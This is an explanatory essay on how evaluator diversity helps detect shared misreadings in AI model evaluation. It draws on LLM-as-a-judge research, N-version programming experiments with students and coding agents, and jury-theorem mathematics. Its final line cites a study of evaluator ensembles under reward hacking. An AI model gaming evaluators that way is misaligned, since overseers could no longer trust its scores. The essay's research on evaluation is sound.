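# Evaluator diversity and the detection of systematic misreadings in AI model evaluation

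## What is a systematic misreading, and why does it matter who judges the model?

Model evaluation means giving an AI model a series of tasks and judging how well it performs them. Developers rely on the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, and customers rely on them to choose between models.

In each task, the model receives an instruction and produces an output, and an evaluator judges whether the output meets the instruction. The evaluator can be a person, a conventional computer program or another AI model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls all three "graders". A language model in this role is an AI judge, though the technical literature usually uses the term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

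Evaluators often work from a rubric, the written criteria that they must apply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, defines a rubric in its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance as a grading framework with discrete scoring levels and explicit criteria for each level. Evaluators make mistakes, so researchers score them by comparing their verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts that the researchers treat as correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec's *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes two common kinds. "Gold labels" often come from experts, while "silver labels" are the majority answer of several annotators, the people who label data. Whoever supplied the labels also had to interpret the task that the model was given.

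### Misreadings and what resembles them

A systematic misreading is a wrong interpretation of an instruction that recurs across a whole class of cases. Suppose a grant office in London has 200 applications, each stamped with its arrival date, and instructs an AI model to mark as late every application that arrived after the 1 May deadline. The stamps put the day before the month, and the model's files include the office handbook, which gives this format. The model nevertheless reads the stamps as month first.

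An application with the stamp 04/05 arrived on 4 May and is late, but the model takes the date for 5 April and lets it through. The stamp 05/04 produces the opposite mistake. The stamp 20/04 causes no trouble, because there is no twentieth month. Suppose that the order of day and month changes the verdict on 40 of the 200 applications. As long as the model keeps to its reading, it will be wrong on the same 40 however often the office runs it. (To say that a model "reads" an instruction in some way is shorthand. It means that the outputs fit one interpretation and not another, and implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.)

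People make the same mistake. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) call it unconscious disambiguation in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a software engineering handbook on ambiguity. A reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind for the only one, and so has no doubt to report.

Random error is different from a systematic misreading. A model that knows the stamp format might still get a few scattered applications wrong, and different ones the next time. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates a human rater's lapses of attention from the rater's "stable response set", the answers the rater would consistently endorse when working with care. Taking more care removes lapses but not a misreading, which belongs to the stable set. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes a similar distinction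 in a statistical model of labelling, which has separate terms for the answer a particular annotator believes to be correct, the difficulty an item poses to everyone, the annotator's standing tendencies, and momentary noise. Averaging over many annotators reduces the noise but does not correct a mistaken belief that they all share.

A misreading is also different from a lack of ability. A model might understand that the date stamps are day-first and still fail because it cannot make out smudged ink. One way to tell the two apart is to restate the instruction with the intended meaning spelled out. If the outputs are then correct, the model already had the ability.

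Ambiguity is harder to distinguish from misreading. Suppose the handbook left open whether an application "arrives" when the post office delivers it or when a member of staff opens it. Neither reading would be wrong until the office chose one. Guerdan and colleagues handle such cases by allowing an item to have more than one correct rating. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with blurred edges, as "tall" does. They exclude terms that can be interpreted in several ways but have one clearly correct sense. The date stamps belong to this excluded group because the handbook specifies which reading is correct. Calling a reading wrong requires an external anchor, which is a check on correctness that does not come from the evaluators. Here the anchor is the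 handbook, but elsewhere it may be the person who wrote the instruction or a test of what happens when the output is run.

People can also disagree because their values differ. If an applicant missed the deadline because of a stay in hospital, two members of staff could agree on the date, the wording and the rule, and still disagree about whether the office should enforce it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It classes misunderstood instructions as annotation error, which clearer guidelines can reduce, and separates them from variation that reflects human subjectivity, which "cannot and should not be eliminated". It groups genuine ambiguity with subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues use five categories (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity) because, they argue, problems that look alike in the data often need different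 repairs.

The number of disagreements within a diverse set of evaluators doesn't show how many misreadings they have caught. When two evaluators disagree, one may have caught a misreading, but the instruction may equally be ambiguous, or the two may want different things. More importantly, a misreading that all the evaluators share produces no disagreement, so it isn't counted. Classifications of annotator disagreement don't cover these shared misreadings either, because they apply only to visible disagreements. One example is the classification in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators.

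### Model and evaluator: four combinations

An evaluator at the grant office now goes through the model's 200 verdicts and marks each as correct or incorrect. The evaluator, the model, or both may misread the stamps, but we assume that neither makes any other kind of mistake.

| | Evaluator reads day-first (right) | Evaluator reads month-first (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads day-first (right) | True accuracy 100%, score 100%, no objections | True accuracy 100%, score 80%, 40 unfounded objections |
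| Model reads month-first (wrong) | True accuracy 80%, score 80%, 40 justified objections | True accuracy 80%, score 100%, no objections |

The score depends only on whether the model's reading matches the evaluator's. In a shared misreading, both are wrong in the same way, but the model earns the same perfect score as it would if both were right, so the results don't reveal the error. When their readings differ, the evaluator raises 40 objections, and anyone who investigates one will end up consulting the handbook, even if the evaluator is the one who misread it.

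Cases like the one in the top right cell have occurred in practice. Anthropic recounts that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found several faulty tasks in one of its own benchmarks. The instructions asked the model to reach a stated score, but the grading required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. Anthropic advises treating a 0% pass rate over many attempts as a likely sign of a broken task. That is sensible, but it relies on people noticing total failure, and it would miss a shared misreading because that raises the score.

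The usual remedy is to read what the model did rather than rely on the score alone. The International Network's guidance lists models "misinterpreting instructions" among the failures that aggregate metrics may not show, and recommends that people review the transcripts. This helps only if the reviewer reads the instruction differently from the model. A reviewer who also takes 04/05 to mean 5 April can check all 40 faulty verdicts and judge them all correct.

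The score can mislead even when agreement is only partial. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that is easiest to follow with 100 items. Suppose human labels are right on 90 of them and wrong on 10. A program that is right on all 100 will match 90 of the labels and score 90%. A program that makes the same 10 mistakes as the labellers and another 10 of its own is right on only 80 items, but it also matches 90 of the labels. A score of 90% could therefore come from a program that is 100% accurate or one that is 80% accurate. To tell which, one has to know the error correlation, meaning how far the program and the labellers go wrong on the same items.

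Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, which is whether the result is correct. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, but teams often take it as evidence of validity too. Harvey and colleagues call this a mistake, because annotators may agree while all misinterpreting the concept in the same way.

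Two popular quality checks have this weakness. Anthropic considers a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Berry and colleagues discuss an older test by the software engineer Alan Davis, in which ten people interpret a sentence from a specification. If their interpretations differ, the sentence is probably ambiguous. Both checks are good at finding ambiguity, but ten Americans would all misread the grant office's stamps in the same way. Berry and colleagues object that an eleventh person might find another meaning. The main reason to recruit a diverse set of evaluators is to find that person.

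### Three places for a misreading

When there is a rubric, the evaluator has to interpret it as well as the task. The model can misread the task, and the evaluator can misread the task, the rubric, or both.

Suppose the grant office's rubric requires evaluators to check the date on each application, meaning the arrival stamp. One evaluator understands the task and knows that the stamps are day-first, but checks the date that applicants write beside their signatures. An application signed on 28 April and stamped 04/05 then seems on time, and the evaluator approves the model's mistake. The rubric needs clearer wording, because a clearer instruction to the model would not help this evaluator.

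Rubrics also deserve separate attention because evaluators share them. Wording that invites a wrong reading can mislead everyone who applies the rubric, however different they are in other respects. Evaluators can also disagree about a rubric while agreeing about the output. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai bar examination where human and AI raters saw the same omission but disagreed about which scoring category it belonged in. The regulation there permitted more than one reading, so the disagreement came from ambiguity rather than a misreading. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that an AI judge and a person may also pick the same winner when the written criteria do not determine one.

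### How evaluators can be differently situated

An evaluator pool is all the evaluators an evaluation may draw on, and a panel is the group whose verdicts on the same item are combined. Members of a pool can differ in several ways that might change how they read an instruction.

- Language and culture: conventions and idioms vary from place to place, and a British evaluator would take 04/05 for 4 May without a second thought.
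- Expertise: a specialist may know the technical sense of a term, or a fact about the subject that rules a reading out.
- Role: the author of an instruction knows what it was for, a user knows what the output has to do, and a maintainer, who must keep the result working afterwards, knows what it will run into.
- Information available: an evaluator with the handbook can look up what an evaluator without it has to guess.
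- Model lineage: AI judges that come from the same developer or grew out of the same underlying model have much of their training in common, and perhaps their habits of interpretation too.
- Method: an executed test runs the output and checks the result, whereas a judgment rests on somebody's view of what the output ought to be.

The information a judge has is easy to underrate because part of it is never written down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the example of essays by language learners, which human raters may judge against other learners' essays. An AI judge given only the text of the criterion has no access to that convention.

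Running a test sometimes avoids the need for interpretation, but somebody still decided what result the test should expect. *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where a single model writes a plan, a program and the tests for that program. It uses the term "interpretive lock-in" for a mistaken interpretation that runs through all three and survives revision. Passing the tests then shows that the program matches that interpretation, but not whether the interpretation matches the task. In the grant office, the model's list would pass a test whose author expected month-first dates.

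### Pools that only look varied

For the purpose of catching misreadings, a pool of evaluators is homogeneous when its members share the same assumption about the part of the instruction that determines its meaning. Homogeneity therefore depends on the instruction. A group of Americans from ten professions is homogeneous when judging how a model reads a British date stamp, but may be very diverse when judging its answer to a question about drug doses.

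It also means that visible variety among evaluators may not help. In their handbook, Berry and two colleagues discuss a requirement to shut off some pumps if the water level in a tank stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. "The water level" could mean the average over those seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that engineers use for fluctuating quantities) or the lowest value. The engineers who built the system assumed the lowest value and noticed no alternative. That reading is dangerous when the tank has large, rapid waves, because each trough can restart the four-second count while the water is far too high. Berry and his colleagues worked in Canada, Germany and the United States, and one of them was a lawyer with a doctorate in mathematics. But none of them knew about the waves, and although they were looking for ambiguities, they report that they saw none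 here and made the same assumption as the engineers.

AI judges can be alike in less visible ways. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that a handful of well-resourced organisations develop the leading models and that many applications run on the same ones, so products with different names may interpret an unclear term the same way. They worry about this even where no single reading is correct, because unanimous judges can make it seem that one is. If one reading is correct but the judges all share a different one, none of them will object to the error.

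Some objections from evaluators who read differently will be unfounded, like the 40 in the top right cell of the table, and someone has to spend time on those too. Whether adding these evaluators is worthwhile depends on whether someone in a more varied pool will object to misreadings that a less varied pool would accept without comment.

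## Do independent readers misread the same specification in the same way?

Software engineers studied a version of this question long before AI models needed evaluators. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, the majority would be wrong on only about three inputs in a million. But the error rate would be much higher if the programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places, for instance because they all misunderstand the same sentence in the specification.

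### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large experiment designed to test this. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

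Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification because another research institute had found ambiguities in an earlier version. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the text, everyone received the answer. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 results that each program produced for each input with those of a reference program, which served as their external standard. They note that researchers in two earlier experiments had treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, and so could not have detected a mistake that both versions shared.

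Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, and in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis every common fault involved both universities. This is evidence against the suspicion that the faults were shared because students at the same university had learned the same bad habits. (A fault is a flaw in the program that causes failures, which are wrong outputs.) The faults were systematic in the same sense as the misread date stamps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain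 in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to their causes in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Sometimes several programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In one example from the original paper, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle that two of the points form at the third. The points are in line if the angle is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. At other times the errors looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but they caused failures on the same inputs because those inputs were special cases that made several steps of the solution difficult.

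Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used a small problem, student programmers and a casual development process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and had also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. They also mention an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose faults caused failures on the same inputs as those of a Virginia student with none, though this is only one pair of programmers.

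It is less clear how many of the common faults were misreadings. Knight and Leveson thought none came from an ambiguity or other defect in the specification, and blamed a poor grasp of geometry and computer arithmetic. But they had edited the specification themselves, so they were not the best people to find its ambiguities. In a later experiment, described in *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, seven faults each appeared in more than one of 20 programs for the same task. Most were trivial and easy to find by testing, but the two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

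### Why people who never meet fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained this by proposing that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. They imagine all the programmers who might have written a program and ask what proportion would get each input wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Suppose that each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one set of conditions and a 60% chance under another, and that both sets of conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses (the average of 16% and 36%), rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Neither coin influences the other, but both respond to the same conditions. Similarly, programs written by people who have never met will fail independently only if all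 inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The difference is small for coins, but it can be large for software, where failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case where the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes 17 under their assumptions about how difficulty varies.

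Voting can even do harm. If 60% of the population would get a particular input wrong, a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority than a smaller one. A British date stamp judged by a mostly American pool would be an input of this kind. (The next section gives the formulas.)

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions written by different methods. In the coin example, suppose the second coin has a 60% chance of tails when the first has 40%, and a 40% chance when the first has 60%. Each coin still lands tails half the time, but both land tails in only 24% of tosses, compared with 25% if they were independent. For programs, this requires the inputs that are hard for one method to be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller prove that this is possible in theory, but they found no simple way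 to choose the methods when two out of three versions must be right, without relying on assumptions that nobody can check in practice.

Applied to evaluators, the theory implies that keeping them apart is not enough to prevent shared misreadings. Separation stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but most of them could still misunderstand the same sentence on their own.

### The same specification, forty years later

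Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They used the 1980s specification word for word. They combined five agent tools with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others to make 23 pairings. Each pairing wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

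Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when independence would predict about 115. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for most of the 115, which makes the excess look milder than in 1986. The excess is much larger within single languages. Each had 419 simultaneous failures, against an expected 24 for Python, five for Rust and three for Pascal. The Shape of Code's recount gives higher figures, with 424 to 426 simultaneous failures in each language against an expected 57 for Python and six each for Rust and Pascal, but it leads to the same conclusion.

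Programs that differed in language or tool often still failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared programs in pairs, leaving out any pair in which one program never failed. Among those that remained, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages and in 87 of the 158 pairs that came from different tools.

### A circle and an angle

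The most common fault concerned the 9th and 14th conditions, which ask whether three points can be "contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three points and compare its radius with the given one. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points.

The two circles are often the same, but they differ when the points form a long, flat triangle. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses all of them, with the third point well inside. The circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault will report that they don't. The error changed the result on about 419 of the million inputs, so a program that contained it had a better than 90% chance of passing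 200 random tests.

An author could make this error by misreading "contained within or on" as "lying on", or by understanding the phrase but wrongly believing that the circle through three points is always the smallest one around them. The outputs would be identical. One faulty program that Ron and colleagues reproduce, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests the second explanation. Its function is named "CircleContainsThreePoints" and begins by checking that no two points are further apart than the circle's diameter. That check would make little sense to someone who thought the points had to lie on the circle. Restating the condition as "the smallest circle that encloses the points" would be a better test, although such explicit wording might also correct the mistaken geometry. Ron and colleagues don't report trying this.

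The 3rd and 10th conditions have a different kind of fault. Each holds if three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is supplied with the input. Under the specification's glossary, programs may measure the angle clockwise or anticlockwise. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, because an angle smaller than π − ε in one direction is larger than π + ε in the other. But the specification requires programs to compare numbers with a supplied function that uses only the six most significant digits.

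Suppose ε is 3, and an angle is 0.141591 measured one way and 6.141594 measured the other way. The first value is just below the lower limit of 0.141593 and differs from it in the sixth significant digit, so the condition holds. The second value is just above the upper limit of 6.141593, but both are 6.14159 to six digits, so the function treats them as equal and the condition fails. Ron and colleagues' reference program measures the angle one way, and programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro that measured it the other way counted as wrong in such borderline cases.

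The glossary explicitly allows both directions, so it would be harsh to call this a misreading. Knight and Leveson's careful editing had not removed the ambiguity, and the programs "failed" only in that the reference program followed the other permitted reading.

Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors stem from weaknesses in the specification. That fits the angle fault but not the circle fault, which was far more frequent and concerned a sentence with a clear meaning. The Shape of Code says people often suggest that using a single specification causes the common mistakes, but its author knows of no published study that tests this. One test would be to give different programmers differently worded specifications of the same task.

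### What voting removed and what it left

Ron and colleagues also examined how much voting helps when programs don't fail independently. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let the majority decide each answer. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice.

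The improvement is real, but almost none of it came from the circle fault. This can be worked out from the figures Ron and colleagues published, though they do not do the arithmetic themselves. They report that 5,452 groups failed at least once and that no group failed more than 419 times, which is also the number of simultaneous failures within each language. If all 5,452 groups had failed 419 times, the mean over all groups would have been 132. The actual mean was 131, so nearly every group that failed must have failed on about 419 inputs.

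The numbers fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two other programs share ten different ones. In that case 5,406 groups contain at least two of the 18 programs, and 46 groups contain both of the other two:

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99

This matches the published mean to two decimal places. The failures on the 419 inputs evidently come from the circle fault, because the Rust programs failed only on the 9th and 14th conditions and also failed together on 419 inputs. The same reconstruction can also be used to split the failures by cause.

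| Mean failures per million inputs | Single program | Group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Circle fault | 157 | 131 |
| All other faults | 230 | less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed almost all the failures that programs did not share, most of which came from the one very poor program. It reduced failures from the circle fault by only a sixth, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. The fault was present in 18 of 48 programs, or 37.5%, and in a majority of the programs in 31% of groups of three. If more than half of the 48 programs had contained the fault, voting would have increased the failures it caused.

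Even when a group's majority vote is wrong, a single dissenting member can help catch the shared error. In 4,590 of the 5,406 groups, two members had the circle fault and outvoted the third, which did not. Anyone who investigated the difference in outputs could have found the mistake. In the other 816 groups, all three members had the fault, so there was no disagreement to investigate.

### Clear instructions and a wider mix of models

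One specification is a narrow basis for general conclusions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. They chose contest problems because the specifications are precise and allow only one correct behaviour, and they removed six that accepted several answers. Ambiguous wording should therefore explain few of the shared failures.

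The programs still tended to fail together. On an average problem, 66% of the pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance, and 72% did so on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes and counted a group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of three achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and groups of five achieved 44%.

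The choice of models mattered most. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the possible improvement, while groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Mixing languages helped less, and mixing prompts hardly helped. The best pairing of models reached 59%, but no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, whose own programs scored 0.98. Someone who can identify the strongest model may do better using it alone, but identifying it requires a trustworthy way to score the models.

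Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they excluded problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed. They also found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of the other models, so the figures may not hold for the best models available now. However, programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. One problem asked whether certain values on a grid were connected, which depends on their positions. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. The test results alone would have made these programs seem much more diverse than they were. In another problem, many programs used a slow method and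 failed on the same large inputs, though whoever wrote them may have understood the task.

Campos (2026), who also worked on the contest study, reports more encouraging early results in *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*. He and his collaborators collected about 19,000 human-written and 49,500 model-written programs for three short problems, and measured how reliable pairs of programs were when only one of the two had to be right. Pairs with one human and one model program often did better than pairs of two human or two model programs. The benefit of diversity varied by problem, but the result fits Littlewood and Miller's idea that different methods can have different weak points.

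### From writing programs to judging outputs

Writing a program is only a rough proxy for judging one. A programmer has to settle on a reading of the specification before writing anything, whereas an evaluator usually sees a finished output that already reflects somebody's reading. An odd output might prompt the evaluator to look at the instruction again, but seeing an output might also make a wrong reading seem natural. The programming experiments can't show which effect is stronger, since none of the programmers judged anyone else's work.

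Disagreements are also easier to find between programs than between evaluators. A computer can compare programs' outputs on a million inputs, whereas an evaluator who reads an instruction differently must first notice that the output conflicts with that reading. Many common faults in programs, such as slow methods and mistakes in geometry, are not misreadings. Two people who would write the same faulty program might both recognise a wrong answer if they saw one, so their errors could be more correlated when they write programs than when they evaluate outputs.

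Still, the two activities overlap when evaluators write tests, because they have to work out the correct output. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest this is because, if programmers are likely to make a certain mistake, the people who construct the test data are likely to make it too.

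## When do more evaluators help, and when can they not?

The usual argument for adding evaluators goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that every member has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the members' mistakes are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. (This holds for odd sizes, which avoid ties.)

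If each of three members is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. When each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less accurate. At 40%, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

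Independence is the condition that is difficult to meet. Programmers who never met still wrote programs that failed in the same cases. Voters also tend to err together, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes to shared evidence, language, concepts and methods.

Considering each kind of case separately can restore independence. Among evaluators who all see the stamp 04/05, knowing one evaluator's verdict may not help predict another's. But the theorem then requires evaluators to be right more than half the time on that kind of case, and on misleading cases they won't be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension. The more circumstances we hold fixed to make votes independent, the more likely it is that some of those circumstances mislead most voters.

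Suppose that 60% of a large pool of evaluators read the grant office's date stamps month-first. All evaluators are right about the 160 applications where the order of day and month makes no difference, but only 40% of them are right about the other 40 applications. The average evaluator is therefore right 88% of the time, which seems accurate enough for a jury.

| Panel size | Majority right, if errors were independent | Majority right in fact |
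|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 85% |
| Very large | 100% | 80% |

Each added pair of evaluators makes the panel slightly worse, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

### The limit on averaging

Many evaluations average scores instead of counting votes. Suppose that k evaluators score an output, and call the difference between a score and the output's true quality the error. Let the errors average zero over many outputs, each with variance s² (the average squared error), and let r be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. The variance of the panel's average error combines k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by k²:

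[ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] / k² = s²[r + (1 − r)/k]

The term (1 − r)/k shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but r does not depend on k, so if r is positive, the variance never falls below s²r. Negative correlation would be better than independence because the errors would tend to cancel, but the average correlation among k evaluators cannot be below −1/(k − 1), which is −0.125 for nine evaluators.

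The effective number of evaluators is the number of fully independent evaluators whose average would be equally precise. The average of n independent errors has variance s²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above gives:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no verdicts, where s² is p(1 − p). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. At that correlation, the effective number for nine evaluators is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. It is 1.95 for five evaluators and 2.52 for a hundred, and it can't exceed 1/r, or just under 2.6, however many are added.

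Large panels can also look more trustworthy than they are. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates an evaluator's lasting bias from the noise that varies between judgments. Averaging twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones. Their noise is independent, though, so averaging reduces it to 29% of a single evaluator's. If the panel repeated the evaluation, it would get almost the same answer, with nearly all of the bias still in it.

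### What pairwise correlation leaves out

The effective number describes the precision of an average and is only a rough guide to how often a majority vote is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to make that estimate by approximating the number of correct votes with a bell curve. In the grant office, the correlation between two evaluators' errors is about 0.55, so nine evaluators have an effective number of 1.7. The approximation predicts that the majority is right 94% of the time, but the true figure is 85%.

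Other models of correlated voting can overstate a panel's accuracy for the same reason. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that, under one such model, the accuracy of a majority of three falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises from zero to one, so a panel would never do worse than a single member. But the proof assumes a particular spread of difficulty across cases, and the date stamps don't follow it. Kaniovski (2008) shows with a different model that enlarging a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate beyond it.

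Two panels can have identical pairwise correlations yet behave in opposite ways. In this artificial example, each panel has three evaluators, A, B and C, who judge four items.

| Item | Wrong in panel X | Wrong in panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | Nobody |

In both panels, each evaluator is wrong on two items and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Panel X's majority is right on three of the four items, but all its members are wrong on item 1. Panel Y's majority is right only on item 4, but at least one member is right on every item. Panel X is much better for voting, and panel Y is better for ensuring that someone objects to each mistake.

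Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that, with three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong together. That rate limits how accurate any method that chooses among the models' answers can be, because no choice is right when all the answers are wrong. In Chen's data, 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%.

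### Finding a fault

Estimating a score takes many evaluators whose errors cancel. Finding a misreading may take only one evaluator who notices it, so the calculation is different. Let q be the share of a large pool who would notice a particular misreading and object to it. If n evaluators are drawn at random and judge separately, the probability that none of them notices is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one does is:

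1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 6% of the pool would notice a misreading, 20 evaluators have a 71% chance of finding it, and it takes 49 to reach 95%. If all the evaluators come from a group that never notices the misreading, the chance is zero however many there are.

Majority rule would discard the discovery, because a majority needs 11 of the 20 evaluators to object and on average only 1.2 do. The chance of at least 11 objections is about four in a billion. An any-flag rule keeps the discovery because it sends an item for review after a single objection, but it also sends every evaluator's false alarms. If 20 evaluators each objected independently to 5% of sound outputs, together they would flag 64% of those outputs.

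*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) compares such rules on a real task, identifying which speakers at city council meetings are members of the public. It uses several versions of an AI classifier, all running on the same model. Counting a speaker as a member of the public when either of two versions did so identified 85% of the members of the public, more than any other combination. Requiring two versions to agree gave the fewest false identifications, and a majority of three gave the best balance. That majority was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point more than the best single version. A majority of three independent classifiers of the same accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time.

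The detection formula also shows why it makes sense to mix groups when nobody knows who will notice a misreading. Suppose the 6% who would notice are all in one half of the pool, so that 12% of group A would notice and nobody in group B would. Twenty evaluators from group A have a 92% chance of finding the misreading, and 20 from group B have no chance. Picking one group by coin toss therefore gives a 46% chance, while taking ten evaluators from each group gives 72%. If the difficulty is known to come from a British date stamp, asking one British person is better still.

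The chance of detecting a misreading also depends on whether the same people judge every item. Suppose the grant office assigns three evaluators to each of the 40 affected applications, for 120 judgments in total, again from a pool where 6% would notice. If the same three people judge all 40, the chance that anyone notices is 17%, because evaluators who misread the first stamp will misread the rest. If each application goes to three new people, 120 people see the misreading and the chance rises above 99.9%.

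### Errors that leave no trace in the scores

An evaluation team that has only its evaluators' scores cannot detect an error that all the evaluators share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

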